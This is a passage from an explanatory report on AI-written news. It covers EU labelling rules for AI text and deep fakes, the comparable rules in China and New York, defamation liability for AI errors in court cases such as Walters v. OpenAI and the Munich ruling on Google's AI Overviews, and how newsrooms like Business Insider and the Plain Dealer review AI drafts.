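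If the summary goes online without anyone reading it, the newspaper has to label it. A council decision is of public interest, even in a small town. The newspaper is legally responsible for its website, but this satisfies only the second condition for publishing without a label.

Now suppose a subeditor only runs a spell-check and fixes a comma. The spell-check misses the error about the closure because every word is spelled correctly. The summary still needs a label because nobody has examined its substance.

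In the third version, an editor with authority over the page opens the article and the council's minutes. She notices that the vote was about a consultation, rewrites the sentence and checks the count before approving the summary. The newspaper can then publish the summary without a label if its contact details are easy to find, even though AI wrote nearly all of it.

After the editor approves the summary, an AI tool shortens it for the homepage to "Council votes to close pool". The exemption no longer applies. The Commission treats text that AI modifies, supplements or reformulates after sign-off as AI-generated, because the editor approved different words. The newspaper can add a label or, presumably, have the editor check the new version. An automatic comma correction shouldn't matter, since the Commission refers to "substantive" intervention.

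The last version of a story is the easiest for a newsroom to overlook, because publishers' systems may write search headlines, shorten the text for phones or translate it after the editors have left for the day. The Commission lists an AI-supported translation as exempt from labelling when a person has reviewed it, which implies that an unreviewed translation needs a label even if the original had no errors.

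### The Code of Practice

The Act doesn't specify what a label should look like. That detail is in a voluntary code for AI companies and deployers. Independent experts drafted the code, and the European Commission (2026) published it on 10 June. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have since accepted it as an adequate way to show compliance. A publisher that doesn't sign the code must show that its own measures are adequate, according to the Commission's page about the code.

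Under the code, the main visual element of a label is the letters "AI". Publishers can use a free EU icon with the word "generated" or "modified", or design an equivalent. In user tests in several countries, people noticed and understood the icons better when they included one of these words. For text, the label belongs above the article, near the headline or in the publication details at the start, and must be visible without clicking. A newspaper may label only the part that AI wrote, so in the council example it could label the summary but not the reporter's article.

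The drafters dropped two ideas. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the versions, shows that the first draft would have made deployers sort their content into "fully AI-generated" and "AI-assisted". The final code makes no such distinction for labelling, and the words on the icons are optional. It also makes clear that deployers need not record each individual review.

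Media companies that already follow editorial standards and are subject to media regulation or self-regulation can claim the exemption through their existing procedures. Other signatories, such as a new AI-run site with no editorial tradition, have to write a policy, name the person or company responsible, publish contact details and describe the staff and steps they devote to review.

By 18 November, 219 organisations had signed the part of the code for deployers, according to the European Commission's list. They include the Lithuanian news sites Delfi, 15min and Lrytas and several Greek news sites, but most are not news companies.

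### Fines and proof

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is lower. A publishing group with a turnover of €1 billion could be fined up to €30 million, and a local publisher with a turnover of €4 million up to €120,000. Authorities must consider how serious the breach was and whether the publisher acted negligently or deliberately. They may treat adherence to the code as a mitigating factor.

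National market surveillance authorities, which also enforce product rules, handle most of the enforcement. They can act on their own initiative or after a complaint from anyone with grounds to suspect a breach. A Dutch reader who notices an unlabelled AI article can therefore complain to the authority, though her country's press council would probably turn her away because it requires complainants to have a personal stake. A fine will not compensate anyone the article harmed.

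It may be difficult to prove that an editor reviewed an article, because the code does not require a record of each review. If a reader complains and the publisher says an editor reviewed the article, the authority has to decide whether to believe it. IPSO faced a similar problem with the *Telegraph* and held the lack of evidence against the newspaper. A market surveillance authority could do the same, and it can ask deployers for information. A publisher without a record could respond that the code did not require one, though prudent publishers will probably keep one anyway.

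### Why editors cannot approve away a deep fake

Article 50(4) covers deep fakes in a separate paragraph, which has no exemption for human review or editorial responsibility. If an editor checks every word of a news bulletin and the company accepts full liability for it, the script needs no label, but a deep fake that reads it aloud does. Evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works may carry a less obtrusive notice. News reporting doesn't qualify, and the Commission applies the ordinary rule to items that are both informative and creative.

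Under the Act, a deep fake is an image, audio recording or video that AI has made or altered, that resembles "existing" people, objects, places, entities or events, and that someone would mistake for something "authentic or truthful". A cloned presenter fits this definition fairly easily, because the presenter exists, the clone sounds like her, and listeners will think that she spoke the words. The Commission gives a very similar example, an AI-generated conversation about the news in the cloned voices of a newspaper podcast's regular presenters and a guest.

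An accurate script doesn't remove the need for a label, because the definition uses the words "authentic or truthful", and a bulletin that is true in every detail is still not authentic if the presenter never read it. It also doesn't matter whether the publisher meant to deceive anyone. The presenter's consent may settle whether the publisher can use her voice, but listeners are still mistaken about who is speaking.

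An invented presenter is a harder case. The Commission considers it enough that the simulated person "can plausibly exist", and it counts realistic AI-generated avatars and personas as persons. On this view, a publisher has to label a lifelike synthetic newsreader even if she resembles no existing person, although a plain reading of the definition would exclude her. A cartoon fox reading the headlines would not be covered, because nobody would take it for a real animal.

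This interpretation fits the rule's purpose, because viewers who believe a person is addressing them are wrong whether the face is copied or invented. But it strips the word "existing" of most of its meaning, since almost nothing is then excluded except fantastical things such as dragons. A publisher facing a fine could reasonably ask a court to follow the wording of the law over the Commission's interpretation. Until a court rules, labelling the presenter is the safer choice and costs very little.

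The code requires audio to open with a short spoken notice and to repeat it, where appropriate, at least after interruptions. If there is a screen, audio also needs a visible label. Video needs a visible label at the beginning, after breaks and, where possible, at regular intervals.

By the same reasoning, a photorealistic portrait of a site's invented journalist probably needs a label, while the AI-written article beside it may not if an editor checked it. The *Lisa* case would probably end as it did at the German Press Council, with a label required for the photographs but not for the recipes.

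### Does the exemption defeat the rule?

The rule can be criticised for exempting the publishers most people read. Almost any established newspaper can claim editorial control, so it can publish thousands of AI-written stories without a label if someone checks them. Cleveland.com tells readers about its Express Desk, but in the EU it could remove that notice if its staff review the stories as thoroughly as the desk's biography suggests. The duty to label falls mainly on sites that publish without checking, and those sites may also neglect to label their stories.

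Stephan-Andreas Casdorff's columns for the *Tagesspiegel* strengthen the objection. If he had submitted them in September, after the rule took effect, a competent editor could have checked them, the newspaper would have been responsible for them, and readers would have had no right under Article 50(4) to be told that AI had written them.

Publishers can reply that editorial responsibility protects readers better than a label does. The code supports part of this argument, since its signatories recognise that labels are meant to show a text's origin, not whether it is trustworthy. A man whom a newspaper wrongly calls a felon gains little from an "AI" icon. He needs an editor who would have caught the mistake or, failing that, a company he can make correct it. The exemption also gives publishers a reason to check AI-written stories, because they can then publish them without a label. Requiring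 a label on every such story would remove that incentive.

The reply is convincing for routine factual news. If an editor has checked a summary of a council meeting against the minutes, most readers lose little by not knowing whether AI wrote the first draft. The reply is much weaker for columns and first-person essays, where readers care whose judgement or experience they are getting. A publisher could also label a story and still answer for it, as Alaska News appears to do when it credits a draft to Walter and lists Cale Green as the reviewer.

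The larger weakness is that publishers don't have to record their checks, so the exemption depends on their word. The incentive to check works only if publishers that skip the check risk being caught, and the drafters gave up the simplest way to catch them. A log entry naming the reviewer and the documents they opened would take a minute per story.

### China and New York

China has required visible labels on AI-generated text, images, audio and video since 1 September 2025, under measures issued by the Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies. AI services must also embed a hidden label in a file's metadata. Platforms must check for it and warn users about content that seems to be synthetic, and people who post such content must declare it. The measures contain no exemption for text that an editor has reviewed, so regulators do not have to decide what counts as a real review,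 but publishers must label AI-generated text even when they have checked it.

The furthest advanced proposal in the United States is New York's FAIR News Act. The first version, from August 2025, was partly a labour bill, with sections on telling news workers about AI, oversight of AI systems and workplace protections, according to the drafts on the New York State Senate's page for *Assembly Bill A8962B* (2025). The final version drops all three sections and keeps the labelling requirement. Whittaker (2026) reported in June, in *FAIR News Act heads to Hochul for signature*, that the Senate had passed it by 53 votes to 7 and the Assembly by 130 to 1. The Writers Guild of America, a union, supported it, according to TheWrap's *New York Passes Legislation Requiring AI Disclosures in News Content*.

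The bill covers news available in New York that generative AI has "substantially composed, authored, or otherwise created". The publisher would have to put a conspicuous notice at the top of the page or have it spoken at the start of a recording. The New York State Senate's text has one exemption, limited to content "eligible for copyright registration".

US copyright law requires a human author, so New York's test depends on who created the wording, while the EU's depends on who checked it. In the third version of the council summary, an editor who compares the AI draft with the minutes and finds nothing to change meets the EU's test, but the summary would probably still need a label in New York because she has added no authorship. If she instead rewrote the whole draft without checking any facts, it would probably need no label in New York but would need one in the EU.

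Spence Purnell opposes the bill in *A Misguided Mandate to Regulate AI in the Newsroom* (2026), an opinion piece for the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government. He says the bill never defines "substantially", so editors would have to guess whether machine transcription or translation counts. The copyright exemption would also require them to decide an unsettled question of federal law for every article. With fines of $1,000 for a first offence and $5,000 for later ones, he expects newsrooms either to label everything or to give up AI, and small newsrooms to suffer most. The fines are much smaller than the EU's, but a newspaper has more reason to fear the state attorney general's powers to subpoena it and to ask a court to stop it from publishing an item.

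Purnell's constitutional objection is stronger than his practical ones. The Supreme Court has long barred the government from interfering in editorial decisions; in 1974 it struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticised. New York's publishers and broadcasters have raised the same objection. Others fear that officials in states more hostile to the press would copy the idea, according to the Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *New York’s FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists* (2026). The argument for a law is that newsrooms can change their own AI guidelines whenever they like and nobody can enforce them.

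On 4 November the FAIR News Act was still among 388 bills awaiting Governor Kathy Hochul's decision. NYPIRG, a New York advocacy group, urged her to sign it in *With Election in Rear View Mirror, Governor Hochul Must Decide the Fate* (2026). On 20 November she vetoed a different bill, which would have made AI services warn users that their answers might be wrong. Campbell (2026), in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*, quotes her concern that it "may present constitutional and pragmatic challenges", partly because it would have covered artistic work that nobody expects to be factual. The FAIR News Act applies only to news media, but it would dictate what the press prints, and US courts have guarded against that more closely than against almost any other state requirement.

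## Who is liable when AI-written news defames someone

A person who has lost work because of a false story usually has to sue for defamation to get compensation, since press council rulings and fines for not labelling AI content don't normally bring the victim any money. Courts have so far applied ordinary defamation law to AI-written text.

Suppose a city publishes a list of building violations that includes a $500 fine against a local builder for putting up a deck without a permit. A newspaper uses AI to turn the list into short stories, one of which names the builder and reports that prosecutors have charged him with fraud. An editor approves the story in forty seconds without opening the list. Two customers read the story and cancel jobs worth $60,000.

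### What the builder has to prove

Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, sets out the four elements of a US defamation claim. The builder has to show that the newspaper published a statement to someone other than him, that it was a false statement of fact about him, that the newspaper was at fault, and that the statement harmed his reputation.

Two of these are easy to prove, because customers read the story and cancelled. Falsity should be easy too, since the court has no record of a charge. US courts forgive small inaccuracies when the gist of a story is true, so printing the fine as $550 would not matter. Falsely reporting a fraud charge does matter, because it implies a crime and dishonesty. Most states also protect fair and accurate reports of official records, even if the record is wrong. The newspaper loses that protection because it misreported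 the list. An AI desk that works from police and court records relies on this protection for nearly every story.

Fault is usually the hardest element to prove. A private person normally has to prove negligence, meaning that the publisher did not take reasonable care. A public official or public figure has to prove actual malice, meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or seriously doubted its truth, not that it acted out of spite. The Supreme Court created this standard in *New York Times v. Sullivan* in 1964. It left the standard in place this summer by declining to hear the lawyer Alan Dershowitz's case against CNN, according to Techdirt's *actual malice*.

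The builder is a private person, so he needs to prove only negligence. If he were running for mayor, he would have to prove actual malice. When a story is about a matter of public concern, though, even he would generally have to prove actual malice to win presumed damages, which a court awards without proof of loss. The builder can show two cancelled contracts, but someone who had only noticed neighbours avoiding him would find it harder to recover damages.

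English law is tougher on publishers. In *Hulton v Jones* (1910), a newspaper had invented a man called Artemus Jones and a story about his affair, and a real barrister of that name sued. *Artemus Jones in the 21st Century* (Cochrane, 2026) explains that the House of Lords held that the publisher's intention did not matter. The same thing could easily happen if a language model invents a name for a swindler and a real person has that name. However, an English claimant has to show serious harm. A newspaper could also argue that it reasonably believed publication was in the public interest, but somebody must have held that belief, which is hard to show if nobody read the story before it was published.

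### Who the builder could sue

The company that publishes the newspaper is the obvious defendant, even if it credits the story to an AI desk. It chose the AI tool, put the story on its website and employs the editor, and US employers are generally liable for what their staff do at work.

The builder may also find negligence easier to prove than if a human had written the story. Quinn Emanuel point out that AI leaves a record of the prompts, the outputs and what the user did next. His lawyer can ask for that record, which would show that the AI changed "fine" to "fraud" and that the output was approved forty seconds later. If the newspaper's AI policy promises that an editor checks every fact, the lawyer will quote that too.

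The editor can be personally liable because she approved the story. She would have to argue that spending forty seconds on it was reasonable care, even though the list was one click away. Claimants sometimes name the editor in a suit but usually want the employer's money.

The reporter's liability depends on what he did. If he only forwarded the list and never saw the draft, he probably did nothing wrong. The same goes for a reporter whose name an editor attached without asking, as happened to Kaitlin Durbin in Cleveland. He risks liability if he pasted the AI's claim into his own story. Haynes Boone, another law firm, describes such a case, in which a reporter asks an AI platform about a college football player and prints its answer without checking. The answer is about a different player with the same name, and the player the reporter asked about sues the reporter, the newspaper and the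 platform.

The AI supplier is the hardest party to hold liable. The builder could argue that the supplier published the false sentence when its software delivered the draft to the editor, since a statement needs only one reader to count as published. But the editor knew that such tools make mistakes, and she had the list. The builder could add that the supplier should have foreseen that a newspaper would print the draft, because US law can hold the original source liable for foreseeable repetition. The supplier would reply that it had told customers in its terms to check the output. The builder would also have to prove that the supplier was at fault, and the best-known American claim failed on that point.

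### The one ruling about someone who published AI output

Of the four court cases that come up most often in discussions of AI and defamation, three concern AI companies whose products gave false answers. Only the fourth, from Beijing, concerns a person who published something AI had made.

MLex's *Beijing court rejects AI defense in defamation case* (31 March 2026) describes a defendant who posted an AI-generated video that damaged a livestreaming company's reputation, then argued that AI was the author. The court rejected this defense and held that people who use generative AI remain responsible for verifying what they publish. It ordered the defendant to apologize publicly on social media and compensate the company for its economic losses. The ruling doesn't bind courts elsewhere, but there seems to be little reason to treat a newspaper, which checks facts professionally, more leniently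 than an individual social media user.

Chinese courts have ruled both for and against AI suppliers. One held Baidu liable and ordered an apology after its AI answers falsely reported that a lawyer had a criminal conviction, according to the OECD's *Chinese Courts Rule Against AI Platforms for Defamation and Copyright Infringement* (2026), an AI-written summary. In January 2026 the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed a user's claim against the developer of a chatbot whose output included a wrong answer and then a promise to pay 100,000 yuan if the answer was wrong. Gowling WLG's *Hangzhou AI hallucination case* explains that liability for inaccurate output depends on the developer's fault. A newspaper trying to pass its liability to a supplier in China would therefore have to show that the supplier was at fault as well as that the output was wrong.

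### Walters v. OpenAI

In 2023 the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a complaint in a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT produced a summary in which the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling from the group. Walters had nothing to do with the lawsuit. He sued OpenAI in Georgia, and on 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for the company without a trial.

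She gave three reasons, each sufficient on its own. The first was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as fact. ChatGPT had warned him that it could not open the document and that the lawsuit was more recent than its training data, and OpenAI warned in its terms that output could be inaccurate. Riehl also had a copy of the real complaint, and he found within about ninety minutes that the accusation was false.

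The second reason was that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault. He argued that it was at fault for releasing software that it knew could invent things. The judge, who considered him a public figure, rejected this under both the negligence and actual malice standards. OpenAI had presented expert evidence of its work to reduce such errors, while Walters offered no testimony, documents or expert report showing negligence. The third reason was that Walters admitted he had suffered no harm.

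Almost none of the defenses that worked for OpenAI would work for the newspaper in the builder's case. Its readers don't have the city's list, they haven't seen a warning from the software, and two of them believed the story enough to cancel contracts. If Riehl had published the accusation, Walters could have sued him and his publisher over an article that readers took to be true. A newspaper could try to use the judge's reasoning on negligence by showing that it, too, worked hard to reduce errors, but that would help only if the work included checking stories.

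The decision comes from a trial court and doesn't bind other courts, but a year later the media law blog Inforrm ranked it among the most significant judicial examinations of how defamation law applies to generative AI. The blog also doubted that, as AI tools become more accurate and familiar, courts will keep assuming readers distrust them.

### Wolf River Electric v. Google

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, noticed in late 2024 that customers were cancelling contracts. Some said Google searches had led them to believe the state attorney general had sued the company over deceptive sales practices. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that no government had ever sued Wolf River. The company sued Google on 11 March 2025, seeking between $110 million and $210 million. It blames Google's AI Overviews, the AI summaries that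 appear above search results, and alleges that the web pages they cited did not support the claim.

No court has yet decided whether Google defamed Wolf River. The company served its complaint in March 2025 with a letter that put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million. Google moved the case to federal court, but in January 2026 the federal judge Jeffrey Bryan ruled that it had asked too late, according to Reason (2026). The case went back to a Minnesota state court and was still in pre-trial in February. No later ruling has come to light.

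In Wolf River's case, unlike Walters's, members of the public believed the statement and took their business elsewhere. An AI Overview with links beneath it also looks much more like a news story than Riehl's exchange with a chatbot does. If a Minnesota jury finds that the links made the false claim more believable, newspapers that attach source links to unchecked AI stories should expect to face the same argument.

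### The Munich ruling on Google's AI Overviews

The Munich Regional Court has given the fullest reasoning so far on whether AI text counts as the statement of the company that displays it. The claimants were a Munich publishing house and a related company. In January 2026 someone typed the name of the publisher's online shop into Google and accepted an autocomplete suggestion to add the German word for "scam". The AI Overview began with "Yes" and described the business as known for dubious practices. It also accused the business of luring customers into unwanted subscriptions and advised readers on what to do.

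The overview's main listed source was a law firm's warning about a different company. The publishers' lawyers complained on 2 February, first by email and then, at Google's request, through an online form. A search on 10 February produced a similar overview, and on 24 February Google asked for more information.

The Munich Regional Court I (LG München I, 2026) granted most of the injunction on 28 May in case 26 O 869/26. It could fine Google up to €250,000 for each breach. The court did not award damages because this was an urgent application to stop the statements. The publishers lost on two points because they had not shown that an alleged link with a debt collector was false, and another statement did not appear in the overviews.

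Google argued that it was only passing on other people's content. The court disagreed because the overview had its own wording and structure and contained claims that were not on any of the linked pages. Google had introduced the AI, and only Google could influence how it worked. The court added that the publishers would otherwise have nobody to sue, since the owners of the linked pages had never made the accusations.

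Google also argued that users know they should check AI answers and could do so by following the links. The court answered with a newspaper law rule under which German courts have long held publishers liable for a false front-page headline that makes sense on its own, even if the article inside corrects it. A newspaper could therefore expect to lose if it defended a false AI summary by pointing to the accurate article underneath.

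Two other parts of the ruling would apply to newspapers. An injunction of this kind does not require fault, so the builder could stop the story in Germany however careful the editor had been. The builder would generally have to prove fault to get damages. The court also gave less weight to free speech where an opinion came from an algorithm and expressed nobody's conviction, which could hurt a newspaper that runs AI-written commentary. An editor who has read the piece and agrees with it has a stronger free-speech argument, as does Mathias Döpfner with his signed polemic.

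SKW Schwarz, a German law firm, finds the same rule in this and another German decision: if readers understand AI output as the provider's own statement, the provider is in principle liable as if it had written it. Google announced an appeal and called the ruling "not yet final", according to Security Management's *Court Holds Google Liable for Incorrect AI Answers*. No appeal decision was known by early December. A ruling by the EU's Court of Justice on a related question on 16 June may have made Google's appeal harder. The court held that a provider whose algorithm decides how and in what order information appears controls that information and loses the liability exemption for hosts, according to London Freelance Branch's *Google is liable as publisher of 'AI' output*.

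### Suits against news publishers

No court is known to have ruled against a news publisher over AI-written copy, but there has been at least one lawsuit. In January 2024 the Irish broadcaster Dave Fanning sued Microsoft and BNN Breaking, a news site that used AI to rewrite other outlets' reports. Microsoft's MSN portal had carried Fanning's photograph with a BNN story about an unnamed Irish broadcaster facing trial for sexual misconduct. The case appears to have produced no published ruling.

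*When AI defames, is a human to blame?* (Satterfield, 2026), written in November, discusses a University of Tennessee coach's US defamation case over AI-generated content. It isn't clear that the defendant is a news publisher.

Court cases over AI-written news may be scarce because publishers settle strong claims and correct many errors before anyone sues. A claimant who doesn't know that AI wrote a story also has no reason to mention it in court papers, so some ordinary defamation cases may already involve AI-written errors.

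### Is it reckless to publish unchecked AI text?

If the builder were a candidate for mayor, his case would depend on whether the newspaper was reckless. In *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), the Supreme Court held that failing to investigate is not enough for actual malice, but that a publisher cannot rely on a source it has obvious reasons to doubt. The court gave the example of a story based entirely on an unverified anonymous phone call. An AI tool seems no better a source than that caller if its own supplier warns that it makes things up.

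The newspaper would answer that actual malice concerns the particular statement. Editors know that reporters make mistakes, but that alone doesn't make it reckless to publish a reporter's story. Suppose one AI-written story in a hundred contains a serious falsehood. RuntimeWire's 1,627 articles would then include about 16 false ones, and it would be almost certain to publish at least one (1 − 0.99¹⁶²⁷ ≈ 1). But the editor could still be 99% confident that any single story was sound. She could therefore be almost certain of defaming someone eventually without seriously doubting any particular story.

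In *Sullivan*, the Supreme Court held that accurate reports in a newspaper's files did not prove that it knew an advertisement was false, because the people responsible for publishing the ad had to know it themselves. By that logic, actual malice would be harder to prove against a newspaper whose AI desk publishes without any human reader than against one whose editor reviewed the material and had doubts. Courts are unlikely to accept a rule that rewards newspapers for not reviewing what they publish. They already have grounds to reject it, since the Supreme Court held in 1989 that deliberately avoiding the truth can amount to actual malice.

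*Walters* helps the newspaper only a little. The judge rejected the argument that releasing error-prone software is enough to prove fault. But OpenAI had warned the only person who read the text, while the newspaper presented the same kind of text to its readers as news.

Publishing an unchecked draft is probably negligent in most cases, and reckless when the publisher had a specific warning. That warning could be an internal audit that found the desk reporting fines as criminal charges, or a software alert that the draft didn't match the list. Even a general warning would be enough if the error rate were high enough, because an editor who knew that one story in three was wrong could hardly claim to believe the next one. No court has said how high the rate must be.

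### Can an AI supplier count as a news agency?

Small newspapers cannot check every report they receive from a distant war or trial. Many US states therefore excuse a publisher that reprints a story from a reputable news agency, a rule that Florida's Supreme Court recognised in *Layne v. Tribune Co.* in 1933. The rule applies only if the publisher does not know the story is false, nothing in it looks suspicious, and the publisher reprints it without substantial change. A newspaper might argue that its AI supplier is also a reputable outside company whose text the newspaper could not have fully checked.

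The comparison between AI suppliers and news agencies fails in the builder's case. A news agency sends reporters, vouches for its story and issues corrections to its customers, whereas AI suppliers warn customers to verify the output. The agency also wrote its story independently, while the AI draft exists only because the newspaper asked for it. The rule is also meant to help publishers that can't get the facts themselves, and this newspaper had the city's list.

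The defence could still apply to some AI-written news. If the Associated Press used AI to write a story, checked it and sent it out as its own, a newspaper that reprinted it would have relied on the agency in the usual way. But if the newspaper used its own AI tool to shorten the story automatically, for example for phones, it could lose the defence without noticing, because a rewrite can easily be a substantial change.

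### Why Section 230 does not fit

Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act protects websites from liability for content that "another information content provider" supplied. Because of it, a newspaper isn't normally liable for defamatory comments that readers post below its stories. It does not protect the newspaper's own articles or anything in its printed edition.

To use this protection for the fraud story, the newspaper would have to argue that the story came from someone else. The software doesn't qualify, because the law defines a content provider as a person or entity. The AI supplier is an entity, but the newspaper chose the tool, supplied the list, gave the instructions and published the result. The definition covers anyone even partly responsible for creating the content, so the newspaper would still be a provider of its own story.

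Quinn Emanuel says it is unsettled whether suppliers have immunity for their chatbots' answers. A recent case about scam advertisements, *Bouck v. Meta*, weighs against immunity. The court imagined scammers asking Meta's AI tool for an advertisement that promised huge weekly returns. It said the AI might add new sales lines such as "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" (quoted in Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter*, 2026). The court allowed claims to go ahead on the theory that such tools can make a platform a creator of the content. Katten cautions that the ruling was preliminary, assumed the plaintiffs' allegations were true, and doesn't bind other courts. The fraud charge resembles the added sales lines because the city's list contained nothing like it.

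### What disclaimers can do

Warnings helped OpenAI because the reader had seen them and had reasons to take them seriously. They have helped Google less in cases over its AI Overviews. The Munich court found no warning of unreliability in the overview itself. In Illinois, James Keene, who describes himself as a former FBI operative, is suing Google over overviews that allegedly said he was serving a life sentence for murdering three women. Google pointed to a notice that AI "may include mistakes". The judge let part of the case proceed in September 2026 because the parties disputed whether the notice had appeared, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026).

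A label such as Alaska News' "AI-drafted" describes how a story was produced, but it doesn't warn readers against believing it. To stop readers from taking the fraud charge as fact, a notice would have to warn them that the story might be invented, and a newspaper that printed this on every article would give people little reason to buy it. The claimant could even cite a disclaimer as proof that the newspaper knew its tool was unreliable.

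### What a prompt correction can do

US courts generally judge fault at the time of publication, so a later correction doesn't undo it. But a correction limits the harm, because a customer who reads it in time may not cancel. Some states also give publishers legal protection for correcting a story. In California, a person who sues a newspaper has to demand a correction within 20 days of learning about the story. If the newspaper publishes a proper one within three weeks, the claimant can normally recover only proven financial losses. The builder could still claim his $60,000, but not damages for humiliation.

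A complaint matters more if the AI produces the statement again. Under US law, an article that stays online usually counts as one publication. An AI Overview is new each time, so a company that repeats a falsehood after a warning can no longer say it didn't know. Keene relies on this argument, saying he complained to Google in May 2025, received a private apology, and found further false statements in overviews as late as September 2026. The activist Robby Starbuck made a similar argument against Meta, which settled in August 2025 and reportedly hired him as a consultant. No court has fully tested the argument.

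The same problem could arise at a newspaper's AI desk. If an editor corrects the story about the builder but leaves the error in the desk's notes or archive, the desk may repeat the fraud charge in a follow-up a month later. The newspaper would then have published the charge after learning it was false, which comes close to actual malice.

By the time of the Munich hearing, Google's AI overviews no longer contained the disputed statements, but the court still saw a risk that they would reappear. Google could have removed that risk by signing a binding promise to pay a penalty if it repeated them. A German newspaper that silently edited an article could therefore still face an injunction.

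### What a supplier contract can do

A newspaper can ask its AI supplier for an indemnity, which is a promise to cover the newspaper's losses. The builder never signed that contract, so he or she can still sue the newspaper for the full amount. The newspaper may then be able to use the indemnity to recover some of the money from the supplier.

Suppliers' standard terms have usually offered customers little protection. The large AI companies tend to promise to protect business customers against copyright claims over output, but they leave accuracy to the customer and cap their own liability at roughly a year's fees. If the newspaper pays $12,000 a year and owes the builder $60,000, it could recover at most $12,000 under that cap, even if the supplier accepted the blame. Under some terms, the customer must also compensate the supplier when somebody sues over the customer's use of the tool.

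A large publisher may be able to negotiate an indemnity for defamation from the supplier. The supplier has no control over what newspapers print, so it would probably insist that the indemnity apply only if an editor had checked the story. The newspaper in the builder's case would have broken that condition, because no editor checked the story in the forty seconds before it was published.

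## AI bylines in working newsrooms and how their errors were corrected

When someone challenges an AI-written story, the publisher has to show what a person checked before it was published. How hard that check is depends on the model's source material and how many other drafts the same person had to read that day.

### Five ways to produce the stories

*Business Insider* gives its model the narrowest range of material. *Business Insider launching AI pilot for “quick news stories”* (Roush, 2025) reprints the memo in which editor-in-chief Jamie Heller announced a month-long pilot on 4 December 2025. Staff choose stories from the site's own archive and add a piece of news. A customised version of ChatGPT writes a short story from this material, and an editor edits it. Heller planned a few stories a day, each with the byline "Business Insider AI News Desk" and a note that AI had created it and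 a person had edited it. According to TheWrap, the early stories included obituaries of chief executives, politics briefs and Powerball jackpots. Heller thought more reporting on such subjects wouldn't necessarily "add a ton of value".

An editor can check a draft like this against a handful of articles the site has already published. The main risk is that those articles are out of date. If one of them calls a woman the finance director and she has since left, the model will probably repeat the old title unless the new item mentions the change. Heller promised to evaluate the pilot when it ended. No published evaluation has come to light, so outsiders don't know how many drafts needed fixing or whether output has grown well beyond a few stories a day.

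The *Plain Dealer*'s rewrite desk began in January 2026 with one specialist, Joshua Newman, who uses a version of ChatGPT supplied by the paper's owner, Advance Local, to draft stories from a reporter's notes and quotations, or sometimes just a press release. The desk mostly produces brief stories from three suburban counties, whose reporters now have to file four a day, according to the Washington Post. Newman and the reporter both check each draft. Together they can check quotations better than an editor could alone, because the reporter usually heard the person speak.

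Leila Atassi, the editor in charge of the desk, admitted that the model invents things and most often gets quotations wrong. She said none of these errors had been published, according to the *Columbia Journalism Review*'s *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (CJR, 2026). The desk was then about six weeks old, and her statement could cover only errors the newsroom had noticed. Staff who spoke anonymously to the Post complained that there were few guardrails. The Cleveland newsroom's editor, Chris Quinn, rejected that, saying a reporter and an editor review every AI draft.

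McClatchy, a newspaper chain in about 30 US markets, uses AI to rewrite stories it has already published. Its "content scaling agent" runs on Anthropic's Claude model. TheWrap's *‘More Stories, More Inventory’* reports that a journalist enters links to one or more McClatchy stories, picks up to five target audiences and sets a length between 200 and 1,500 words. The tool also makes bullet-point summaries, video scripts and explainers worded to do well on Google. In April 2026 the *Miami Herald* used it to produce a 212-word version of a nearly 1,100-word story about a supermarket chain that might retire its customers' weighing scales.

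McClatchy requires a person to review every version. It has not published a total. At a staff meeting in March, Eric Nelson, its vice president of local news, said, "We need more stories and we need more inventory."

*Fortune* launched its AI-assisted section, Fortune Intelligence, in mid-2025, and a memo required human oversight at every stage, according to Semafor's *Fortune and Axios warm to AI* (2025). Nick Lichtenberg, who runs the experiment, gives the model press releases, investment banks' research notes and companies' surveys. Sometimes he starts with only a general idea and has AI gather the sources. He told the Reuters Institute that he makes the last human judgement on every word, which means "hyper-speed checking" between documents. He also said he has had "AI brain fry". The stories run under his name, and *Fortune* explains on his author page that some of them come from Fortune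 Intelligence and were developed with AI.

He produced more than 600 AI-assisted articles in eight months, according to TheWrap's *McClatchy Journalists Revolt Against AI*. That is about three and a half per working day, or a little over two hours each if he did nothing else. Two hours is enough to check a story built on one research note. But the person who prompted the model and shaped the draft is also its final checker, and people are poor at spotting mistakes in text they have already decided is right.

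The business site Quartz publishes so many articles under one name that there is little time to check them. Waugh (2026), in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter*, counted at least 52 articles by Cris Tolomia on 8 October. He put the total at about 20,000 words a day, mostly rewritten from other sources, apparently with heavy use of AI. A reporter who worked eight hours without a break would have nine minutes per article, and one who worked all 24 hours would have 28. It isn't clear whether anyone else reviews the stories, and readers get no biography or email address for the author.

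AI-written aggregation at Quartz dates back at least to its previous owner, G/O Media. Staff there complained that the site was publishing AI-generated articles assembled from reporting by TechCrunch, CNN and others, according to CJR's *In a Volatile Landscape for AI and Labor Rights*.

### When AI gets the byline

*Business Insider* promises to label anything "fully generated by AI", according to the policy quoted in MediaPost's *'Business Insider' To Publish AI-Created Stories Under Business AI Byline*. The company also lets staff use approved AI tools to help draft their own stories, for which it promises human oversight but no label.

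An AI draft that an editor tidies for Business Insider's AI News Desk carries an AI byline and a note, but if a reporter tidies and signs the same draft, readers may see only the reporter's name. Even the promise to label fully AI-generated work came after pressure from journalists, according to the union statement in Roush (2025), *Business Insider union slams AI effort*.

In Cleveland, the Express Desk shares the byline when a reporter has done very little, such as forwarding a press release or a meeting transcript. If the reporter gathered the facts, only the reporter's name appears, even though AI wrote the draft. According to the Post, every AI-drafted piece ends with a note about AI. But Quinn told CJR that he sees AI as a tool like Microsoft Excel, whose use the paper never disclosed, so it isn't clear how consistently the note appears.

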